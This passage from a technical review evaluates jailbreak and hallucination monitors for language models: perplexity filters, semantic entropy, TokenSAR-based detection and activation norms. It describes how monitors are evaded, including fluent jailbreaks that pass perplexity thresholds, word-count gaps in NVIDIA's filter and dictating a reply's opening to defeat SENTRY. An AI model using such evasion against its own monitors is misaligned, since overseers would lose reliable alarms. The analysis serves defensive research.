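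The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and its F2 score implies only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

### A filter in current use

Perplexity filters are still available. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the 2026 documentation of a feature in its NeMo Guardrails library, describes one that operators can place in front of a chatbot. The filter uses gpt2-large to compute the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt, and flags the prompt if either is above 1845.65, or about 7.5 nats per token. According to NVIDIA, this catches 49 of 50 garbled attack strings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%.

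NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 strings used to measure detection, which guaranteed a result of 49 out of 50. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the filter detects new strings, though Alon and Kamfonas's results suggest that it would catch most of them. The false-alarm rate comes from a mixture of public datasets, and NVIDIA warns that the filter is meant only for English and will yield "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code".

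The filter examines only strings of more than 20 words, and it counts anything between two spaces as a word. It therefore skips the two-word query in a rare language, along with most of the short prompts that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. It would also skip a paragraph of Chinese, which is written without spaces and so would count as only a word or two. Some of the low false-alarm rate presumably comes from this rule rather than from perplexity.

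The same library has a second test that treats low perplexity as suspicious in long prompts. It divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and, by default, flags anything above 89.79. An input of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the test flags it. Jailbreaks written by people are often long and predictable in this way. In NVIDIA's data, the median jailbreak scored 47.32 and the median ordinary prompt 2.40, but the groups overlap heavily, and the highest score, 3,418.62, belonged to a prompt labelled as ordinary. At the default threshold, the test catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts. Among these false alarms, NVIDIA found some mislabelled jailbreaks and many prompts that read like the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot.

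An operator who runs both tests gets alarms for text that is too improbable and for text that is too probable.

### Fluent attacks

Later studies have mostly confirmed the limit that Alon and Kamfonas found. In Google's tests on planted emails, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested an attack that had little effect on perplexity. On two classification tasks with Qwen2.5, the attack raised the average perplexity of 9 of 21 inputs and the maximum perplexity of only 2. Perplexity varied so much between inputs that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses. The study concluded that a perplexity filter might be useful alongside other defences but was not practical by itself.

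Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used perplexity as a baseline for their own method. They compared jailbreaks with an equal number of benign prompts on six open models.

| Kind of jailbreak | AUROC of perplexity, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Automatically evolved, but natural-sounding | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Written by people, first group | 0.49 to 0.53 |
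| Written by people, second group | 0.68 to 0.69 |
| Fixed format | 0.007 to 0.027 |

The filter does worse than chance on the family in the last row, rating the jailbreak as more normal than the benign prompt in at least 97% of pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format, which makes the text more predictable than an ordinary question. An operator who knew about this family could reverse the scale and detect it almost perfectly, but the garbled strings would then look like the most normal prompts of all. Reversing the scale would not help with the first group written by people, because an AUROC near 0.5 is close to chance in either direction.

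In the most recent test, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited defences on six open models and found that a perplexity filter did not fire once in 3,000 records of fluent attacks. Perplexity is therefore good evidence about one style of attack, but a low score is no evidence that a prompt is safe.

### Unfamiliar images that score as normal

Two older lines of research show why perplexity also fails to distinguish nonsense from novelty. One began with images. A generative image model can assign a probability to a picture much as a language model does to a prompt, with surprisal averaged over the picture's colour values instead of over tokens. Researchers report this average in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more probable picture.

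Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. New photographs from CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a set the model had never seen, scored 2.389. The model therefore rated the unfamiliar pictures as more probable than the familiar kind. Images of a single flat colour scored 0.589, the most probable of all. The reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN appeared in three types of model, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it.

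Nalisnick and colleagues think this happens because the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, with roughly the same average colour values but less variation. The house numbers look more normal because they stay near the middle, like the narrow spike in Lin and Gu's example. The researchers could raise the likelihood of any picture by making it greyer. A model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood, so the effect ran in only one direction.

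The row of exclamation marks and the fixed-format jailbreaks are similar cases in text. They are simpler than normal prompts, and a filter that flags only high perplexity misses them.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers one of several corrections. It trains its second, background model on normal data in which a random 10% to 20% of the values have been replaced, which destroys the meaningful structure and leaves only the background. With pictures of clothing as the normal data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The paper's other test, which is closer to text, used a model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. The model was trained on known classes of bacteria and used to recognise sequences from classes discovered later. There the correction raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. Unfamiliar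 bacteria resemble known ones far more than digits resemble clothing, and a new topic in a familiar language may be a similarly hard case.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid training a second model. They found that the likelihood of a picture depended mostly on how simple it was, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 between likelihood and the size of the compressed file for models trained on CIFAR-10. They therefore subtract that size:

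*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*),

where *L*(*x*) is the length of the compressed picture, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A flat-coloured picture has a low surprisal, but it compresses to almost nothing, so little is subtracted and *S* stays high. In effect the compressor supplies the second density that a ratio needs.

| Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC after the correction |
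|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The corrected score is clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs of any kind, but it doesn't help separate novelty from nonsense and may even make that harder. Before the correction, the house numbers scored as probable and the random noise as improbable, so the two were easy to tell apart. After it, both score as suspicious, so an alarm could indicate either one.

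Another proposal is to test whether the likelihood is typical, so that unusually high values also raise an alarm. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, found that this caught several of the reversed cases. But Serrà and colleagues point out that the test needs a batch of inputs of the same type. A chatbot's monitor has to judge prompts as they arrive, and a batch of mixed traffic would contain inputs of different types.

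### The noisy television

The other line of research is about agents that explore. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and it may learn nothing if rewards are very rare. Researchers therefore add a bonus for curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the bonus for taking action *a* in situation *x* and arriving in situation *x*′ is

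*r* = −log *p*(*φ*(*x*′) | *x*, *a*),

where *φ* extracts features from the image that the agent sees. This is surprisal again, except that here the agent seeks high values and a monitor is wary of them. The agent learns to predict familiar places, their bonus shrinks, and it moves on to new ones.

Random outcomes keep producing a bonus even when the agent has a perfect model of the world, because the expected bonus then equals the entropy of the outcome. A television that switches at random among 30 equally likely channels gives a bonus of ln 30, or 3.4 nats, at every press of the button, however many times the agent presses it, whereas a new room gives a bonus only until the agent has learned what it looks like. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this "noisy TV" problem back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

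Burda and colleagues tested how a noisy television affected an agent that had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal, its only source of reward. The agent never reached the goal without a curiosity bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. Adding the television, and an action to change its channel, drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

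Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction can fail, and all four have counterparts in prompts:

- The predictor has seen few similar examples. This is novelty, and the Faroese question is a case of it.
- The outcome is random, as with random typing.
- The predictor lacks information or is too simple. A message that reads "continue" is hard to predict without the conversation before it.
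- Training failed to find a good predictor that was available, so the score is high for text that a better-trained model would find easy.

Only the first reason is useful to a curious agent, and the agent can't tell from the size of the error which reason applies. Burda and colleagues address this by giving the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it. A second network, with fixed random weights, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the agent learns to predict those numbers. The same observation always produces the same numbers, so the error should be high only for observations unlike earlier ones.

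That works if the noise is in what happens next, but not if every observation is itself new noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that when the method received the television's pixels, each visit produced a new picture, and the agent was attracted to the noise much as before. A prompt monitor has the same problem. Any long enough string of random typing is almost certainly new, so it is unfamiliar but of no interest.

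An older remedy, also Schmidhuber's, rewards improvement in prediction instead of error. With practice, an agent gets better at predicting a new room, but not a random channel. This improvement is difficult to measure. In *Curiosity-Critic*'s tests, rewarding the drop in error after each learning step worked much better than rewarding raw error, but on average ended slightly worse than exploring at random, because chance fluctuations on the noisy parts looked like progress. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) instead adds a learned representation to the agent's model to separate "noise" from "novelty". Both methods need more than surprisal to make this distinction.

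A perplexity filter has less information than these agents because it scores a prompt only once and its scoring model does not learn from it. A long prompt could roughly substitute for that learning. The surprisal of later tokens might fall as the model picks up the patterns of a Faroese text, but would stay high through random characters. The filters described here lose this information by averaging over tokens. Replacing the scoring model could also help, since a model trained on more Faroese should assign the question a lower perplexity, while no training would make random characters predictable. But an operator who has one score from one model can't tell how far better training would lower it.

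### The five cases

None of these studies tested the five example inputs, but their results suggest what a perplexity filter would do with each.

| Input | High-perplexity threshold | NVIDIA's beginning-and-end filter |
|---|---|---|
| Request to make an email polite | Passes | Passes |
| Garbled attack string | Flagged, if the filter uses windows or the prompt is short | Flagged, if the prompt has more than 20 words |
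| Random typing | Flagged if irregular, passes if one key repeats | Skipped, unless it contains many spaces |
| Driving licence question in Faroese | Probably flagged | Skipped if it has 20 words or fewer |
| Birthday of an obscure person | Passes, unless a small window isolates the name | Skipped |

With a plain threshold, the operator can't tell whether an alarm came from the attack string, the random typing or the Faroese question. NVIDIA's filter appears to pick out the attack, but it does so by counting words. If the Faroese question came in a 50-word letter, the filter would score it and, according to NVIDIA's warning, would be much more likely to raise a false alarm.

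Another limit is that the filter cannot detect a made-up answer, because it computes its score before the model answers. Suppose the birthday question has ten tokens, seven at 3 nats and three, for the unusual name, at 9. The average is 4.8 nats and the perplexity about 122, far below the thresholds of 1,000 and 1,845.65. Lowering the threshold to catch the question would flag a great many unusual but answerable ones, and the score would still be the same whether the date that follows is right or made up.

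## Uncertainty in the output: entropy

An entropy monitor uses the model's answer, unlike a perplexity filter. Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

### Uncertainty about words

A monitor that scores a whole answer by token entropy usually averages the entropy over the answer's token positions. This requires only the one answer the user sees.

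The average mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model has not learned an obscure researcher's birthday and makes up a date in a ten-token answer. Eight of the tokens are easy to predict, such as "was born on", and have an entropy of 0.1 nats each. The other two are the month and the day. All 12 months are equally likely, as are all 31 days, so these tokens have entropies of ln 12 = 2.5 and ln 31 = 3.4 nats. The average is 0.67 nats. Now suppose the model states a fact it has learned well, but at each of ten positions it splits its probability evenly between two equally good words. The average is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the monitor rates the learned fact as slightly more suspicious than the made-up date.

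Short answers cause the opposite problem. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models answering multiple-choice questions tend to give each token a probability above 0.999 even when the answer is wrong, so token entropy is close to zero for right and wrong answers alike. In one example, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen wrongly chose "D" with a token entropy of 0.000. Five more samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats.

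The two figures can't describe the same probabilities, because an answer with a probability above 0.999 would almost never change from one sample to the next. The five samples presumably came from a higher temperature setting, which evens out the model's probabilities before it picks a token. Resampling can therefore reveal alternatives to the original answer, but how many depends on the settings.

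### Uncertainty about meaning

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to ignore wording. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, given the question. In reply to "What is the capital of France?", the answers "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group.
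3. The monitor computes the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c, where *p*_c is the probability of group *c*.

The full version estimates *p*_c by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the ten answers, so it works even if the model's provider hides the token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

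Suppose the ten answers to a question fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, and the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, against 2.30 for ten different answers. Other cases are less helpful to a monitor:

| Ten answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at a fact the model doesn't know | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| The same wrong answer every time | 10 | 0 |
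| "What is the capital of Georgia?", answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| A drug's target, answered rightly or wrongly | 5, 5 | 0.69 |

The repeated error gets the best possible score. The last two rows get the same score, although each answer about Georgia is right under one reading of the question and half of the answers about the drug are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of the last kind, in which a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and noted that doing so could improve the method.

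Each question also gets a single score, whichever answer the user sees. In the first row, the group of four answers may be correct, but a user who received one of them would get the same warning as a user who received the answer that came up once.

Ten samples can miss some of the variation. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and varies otherwise, all ten samples will agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the monitor will then report no uncertainty.

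Grouping can fail too. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### What semantic entropy was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues built the method only to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. They excluded common misconceptions, "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They expected these to need other methods, since a model may repeat the same error every time.

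They tested six open models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because models that had the passages made too few mistakes to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy picked out wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. An entropy computed from the probabilities of whole answers, without grouping, reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698.

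These figures cover all wrong answers, including kinds the method isn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. The tests did not include attacks or nonsense, so they don't show how semantic entropy would behave on either.

Longer answers are harder to check, because two biographies of one person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes many more calls to the model than checking a short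 answer does.

Later results depend heavily on the model and the questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.84 for the original method with Gemma-7B on the same five sets of questions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.53 to 0.65 for it with GPT-4o mini on eight sets.

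Semantic entropy does miss the errors that Farquhar and colleagues set aside. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Incorrect answers varied a little more than correct ones (average entropy 0.115 versus 0.060), but the AUROC was just 0.58.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a similar divide across six open models. Semantic entropy did better than every other score they tried when the model lacked the knowledge to answer, including on questions about things that don't exist. It did poorly when the model misused a passage it had been given. On passages that contradicted themselves, for example, its AUROC with Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. Hajji and colleagues conclude that contradictory passages lead to consistent answers instead of varied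 ones. Semantic entropy could therefore flag the obscure birthday and still miss a false summary of a document the user has pasted in.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies these blind spots. It sorts wrong answers into four types by whether they stay the same across samples and whether the model gave them high confidence.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer every time |
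|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: consistency scores and judges can detect it | Entrenched: only an independent judge can |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: all three kinds of score can detect it | Knotted: token-probability scores and judges can |

The table covers three families of score. Consistency scores, such as semantic entropy, compare several answers. Token-probability scores measure the model's confidence in one answer. Judge scores come from a language model that rates whether the answer is correct. The judge can make the same mistakes as the original model if the two learned from similar data.

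Chauhan uses "Confabulation" for only one of the two types in which the answers vary, but Drift is also confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. A model can have high average confidence in each answer and still keep changing it. For example, this can happen with a made-up birthday if most of the words in the answer are predictable and confidence is low only at the date.

Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 15 scores: six based on consistency, five on token probability and four from judges. The consistency scores used five samples per question. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, which covers general trivia; HaluEval, which Chauhan treats as adversarial; PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame; and SelfAware, which supplied 500 unanswerable questions.

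| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| HaluEval | 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| SelfAware | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Each entry gives the range of AUROCs for the best score in each of the three families. No family was best throughout. On TriviaQA, the scores were much worse at finding GPT-4o's errors than Llama's. Chauhan attributes this to a stronger model making fewer mistakes, a larger share of which are Entrenched. GPT-4o did get 80% of these questions right, against 59% for Llama. But on PopQA the best scores worked better on GPT-4o than on Llama, so these results don't show that detection generally gets harder as models improve.

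### How well the scheme holds up

Chauhan assigned answers to types by taking the best consistency score and the best token-probability score for each model and dataset, and splitting each at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Any answer on which the two scores disagree is therefore Drift or Knotted by definition, so finding that disagreements fall into those two types does not confirm anything. Chauhan acknowledges this and relies on two other tests.

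One test uses wrong answers on which a judge and a consistency score disagree. If the scheme is right, most of these should be errors that the model repeats. For Llama on PopQA, 72% were. But for GPT-4o on the same dataset, 70% were of the Confabulation type, which both the judge and the score should detect. Chauhan counts this as support for the scheme, which is hard to reconcile with the table above.

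The other test uses labels that don't come from any score. Chauhan predicted that questions about little-known subjects, with at most 100 Wikipedia page views a month, would mostly produce Confabulation. Confabulation was the most common type for all three models, at 50% for Llama and 38% for each of the others. But about 30% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini looked Entrenched. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes repeatedly and confidently gives a common answer, such as "politician". A monitor based on semantic entropy might therefore detect an invented birthday but miss an invented occupation for the same person.

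For popular subjects, Chauhan predicted Entrenched errors, and between 53% and 87% of the answers had that pattern. But the test included correct answers, which are usually consistent and confident too, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Also, only 45 questions were about popular subjects, and only Llama's results on them differed clearly from its results on moderately popular subjects.

HaluEval was expected to produce errors that the model repeats (Entrenched or Knotted). Together, these two types made up 74% of GPT-4o's answers and 78% of Gemini's, but only 58% of Llama's. Most of Llama's other answers were classed as Confabulation.

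Chauhan graded 88% to 93% of the models' responses to the unanswerable questions as confident fabrications, and all three families of score performed close to chance on these questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had AUROCs below 0.5. The worst, at 0.331, came from asking the model whether its own answer was true. Combining scores did not help, and the combinations' AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Chauhan calls this a "universal blind spot" and argues that scores based on the output must fail if a model repeats a confident invention and the judge doesn't know the answer either.

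That argument is sound when a model really does repeat an invention, but the data support it less well than Chauhan suggests. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the best consistency score on these questions checked whether answers matched word for word. The score was 0 for every question, and the threshold then classed all 500 as consistent. The classification is therefore no evidence that these two models repeated themselves. Llama's classification is more informative, with 62% of its answers in the Entrenched type and 27% in Drift.

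The grading may also have overcounted fabrications. A response counted as correct only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", so a response that expressed doubt in other words counted as a fabrication. Even so, an operator should not assume that low entropy means a question has an answer.

Chauhan also checked whether the missing information was present inside Llama, using a probe trained to recognise correct answers to TriviaQA. On the unanswerable questions, the probe fell to chance when it used the model's last layer (AUROC 0.43) but reached 0.63 at an earlier layer. This signal is weak, and the earlier layer was the only one of the four tested that remained distinguishable from chance after a correction for multiple tests.

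Chauhan recommends identifying unanswerable questions before scoring and having the model decline them. This would avoid the blind spot, but the operator would need another monitor to identify those questions.

### Where in the answer the uncertainty lies

Sampling five or ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to get more information from a single answer. Villani and colleagues argue that averaging the token entropy discards useful information. In the invented birthday, nearly all the entropy came from the day and the month. The well-known fact with interchangeable wording had about the same average, but its highest token entropy was only 0.69, compared with 3.4 for the birthday.

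To see whether such differences are common, they collected 500 answers from each of ten models on each of eight question sets and compared the token entropies of faithful and invented answers. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. After they removed the difference in averages, the shapes of the distributions differed significantly in all 80.

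This is good evidence that the average leaves out some information, but the effect is small. In the typical combination, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 10 percentage points. Some difference in shape is also expected, because entropy can't fall below zero and many tokens in an ordinary answer are close to it. The distribution for invented answers is therefore unlikely to be the same one moved up by a constant amount.

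Villani and colleagues used the finding to build the Calibrated Entropy Score. It compares an answer's average entropy *h̄* and highest entropy *h*_max with a reference set of tokens:

CES = √[*F*₀(*h̄*) · *F*₀(*h*_max)],

where *F*₀(*h*) is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of *h* or less. If an answer's average is above 80% of the reference tokens and its highest value above 99%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89.

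The Calibrated Entropy Score improved only slightly on the plain average. In the detailed results for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the AUROC changed by between −0.013 and +0.021, depending on the questions. The researchers also used the same 500 answers to build the reference set and to test the score. It may be more useful to an operator that the score needs only one answer, yet across all 80 combinations it was statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy, which needs several. Villani and colleagues note that the score loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens, and that no test of this kind can work if a model has learned something false and states it with its usual confidence.

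High token entropy is also common in true statements. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested token scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units such as names, dates and phrases. About 15% of the units were false. When the researchers scored the text with Llama-3-8B and chose the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, token entropy flagged 86% of the false units, but only 17% of all the units it flagged were false. Flagging units at random would have given about 15%. The AUROC was 0.57.

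Names caused many of the false alarms because a name is hard to predict even when it is right. The best of the five scores, which looks specifically at names and similar words, reached an AUROC of 0.78 but flagged the correct film title "A Bronx Tale". *Enoki* (2026), which extracts individual facts from the text and verifies them, has since reached 0.80 on the same data.

The study also found that the scoring models were least confident at the start of a sentence and grew more confident towards the end, even though false units were more common near the end. Of the units in the first six words of a sentence, 9% were false, compared with 36% in the last six.

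These results call for caution because Llama and the other models scored text that ChatGPT had written. Their entropy measures how predictable the text was to them, and ChatGPT's own uncertainty might have been a better guide. The problem with names would probably remain, though, because a model that has learned a fact may still spread probability across several true things it could mention next.

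### A hallucination score as a jailbreak alarm

High uncertainty in an answer can indicate that the model invented it. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should also indicate an attack. Safety training teaches a model to refuse openly harmful requests, so it should be confident when it refuses them, as it should be when it answers ordinary requests. A jailbreak pushes the model into text that has few precedents in its training, so its uncertainty should rise.

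Their detector, SENTRY, uses a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers had designed to detect hallucinations in answers to questions. For an answer with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the score is

TokenSAR = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · [−ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)],

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. The weight *w*ᵢ depends on how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is removed, and the weights add up to 1. Despite the word "entropy" in the paper's title, this is a weighted average of surprisal. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%, and a score of 0.44 to one of 64%.

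SENTRY lets the model write ten tokens and searches them for phrases such as "I cannot". If it finds one, it assumes the attack failed. Otherwise it computes TokenSAR for the ten tokens and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold so that 75% of harmless prompts score below it, which requires no examples of attacks.

They first tested it with 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks, then with 600 prompts split equally among these classes. The table gives average TokenSAR scores for the first test and F1 scores for detecting jailbreaks in both tests. F1, calculated as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), weights precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) equally.

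| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Jailbreak | F1, 150 prompts | F1, 600 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.75 | not reported |
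| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | not reported | 0.35 |

Jailbreaks score far above everything else on the first six models, but below the harmless prompts on the last two. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak in the first test, so there was no successful attack to detect. Vicuna confidently answered 96% of them. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, which fits their reasoning. But it also means that the signal fails on a model that especially needs it.

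Weighting the tokens by importance did not always help. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the F1 from 0.69 for a plain average to 0.84. The plain average did equally well on Llama 2 and better on Vicuna, where its F1 was 0.67. SENTRY had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to recognise harmful content, on all the models except Vicuna in the first test. But Llama Guard received only ten tokens of each answer, which is often too little to show whether the content is harmful.

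The separation may come more from the form of the jailbreaks than from their purpose. In the first test, all 50 prompts for a given model used the same wrapping and differed only in the harmful request inside it. For most models, the wrapping contained instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona, communicate in a "cipher code" and not refuse, with colour names and digits scattered through the text. Any request in such a wrapping might lead to an uncertain reply. Putting harmless requests in the same wrapping would have tested this, but Rubenbauer and colleagues don't report doing so.

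The results for DeepSeek support this suspicion. The lower and upper quartiles of its jailbreak scores were both 0.81, so at least half of the scores were almost identical. The most likely explanation is that the model began its replies with the same words, whatever the harmful request was.

False alarms are a problem even with ordinary prompts. By design, the threshold flags a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold was 0.21. On 2,000 more prompts that the model hadn't refused, the middle half of the scores averaged 0.24, so the threshold would probably have flagged more than half of them. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, since the researchers counted any prompt the model answered as harmless. But the result hardly supports their conclusion that 50 prompts are enough to set a threshold.

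The harmless prompts among the 600 came from XSTest, a collection meant to reveal when models refuse safe requests. They were the study's closest match to unfamiliar but legitimate input. Rubenbauer and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.7 on XSTest, which they call conservative. If these figures refer to recognising the harmless prompts, as seems likely, about 30% of those prompts were wrongly flagged.

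The paper lists several other limits. The researchers tested only small open models, and they assume that attackers won't write prompts to keep the score low. An attacker could presumably keep it low by dictating the first ten words of the reply, since the model would then be confident of each one. The paper also warns that the method may do worse in languages with little data, because it uses a language tool to judge the importance of words. The tests used an English tool, whose weights for a reply in Faroese would mean little.

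The study did not test nonsense or questions that invite confabulation. Leaving out the questions matters more, because TokenSAR was designed to give made-up answers a high score. If a user asks for an obscure researcher's birthday, the model may reach the made-up date within ten tokens, and the day and month will have a high surprisal and probably a large weight. In the earlier example, where the model has no information about the date, the expected score would be 0.67 even with equal weights. That is higher than the average for jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B and more than three times the threshold.

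*HalluEntity* gives some reason to expect a weaker response in practice. TokenSAR's weighting had an AUROC of 0.67 there and missed about half of the false units, partly because removing one word of a name often leaves the sentence's meaning almost unchanged. A simple test would settle the matter by running SENTRY on jailbreaks, harmless requests in the same wrapping, random typing and questions about obscure people, then comparing the scores. Without that test, an operator who receives a SENTRY alarm can conclude that the model was unsure how to begin its reply, but not that someone was attacking it.

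## The size and shape of hidden activations

A monitor can use a model's activations instead of its probabilities or finished answers. The simplest score is the length of a single activation vector. Other scores measure how far the vectors for a whole text spread out.

### Length as a sign of unfamiliar input

The norm measures an activation's length but not its direction, so two activations can represent different things and get the same score. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a norm of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5.

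The idea that an unusual length marks unfamiliar input comes from image classifiers, which often produce longer activations for the kinds of image they were trained on. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain this by showing that the norm, or length, acts as the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network. Suppose a layer has four units whose values can't be negative, and that the first and third count towards "cat" while the second and fourth count against it. A typical cat produces (2, 0, 3, 0). The evidence for "cat" is 2 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 5, which equals the sum of the entries, a simple measure of length. The evidence and the length are equal because only the units that count towards "cat" are active. Park and colleagues prove that the difference between them disappears as training makes the active units match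 those that count towards the class.

The match can fail for an unfamiliar image. If the image produced activations of (1, 1, 1, 1), the net evidence for "cat" would be 0, but the sum would still be 4. If the norm is a confidence score, it should also share the weaknesses of other confidence scores, which miss many unfamiliar images.

Park and colleagues also trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label. The norm separated unfamiliar images from the training images even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. With random labels, the norm did not separate unfamiliar images from new photographs of the same kind as the training images. A large norm can therefore simply mean that the network has memorized an image.

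The rule doesn't hold for image models in general. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. In a stronger classifier, they found that norms varied widely between and within categories of normal image. Images of a single flat colour often had small norms. When they divided every activation by its norm before measuring its distance from the reference set, detection improved consistently across 44 models, which suggests that differences in norm had mostly been hurting detection. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also mentions reports from face recognition that the norm reflects image quality, so a blurred photograph of a known person might look as unfamiliar as a photograph of a stranger.

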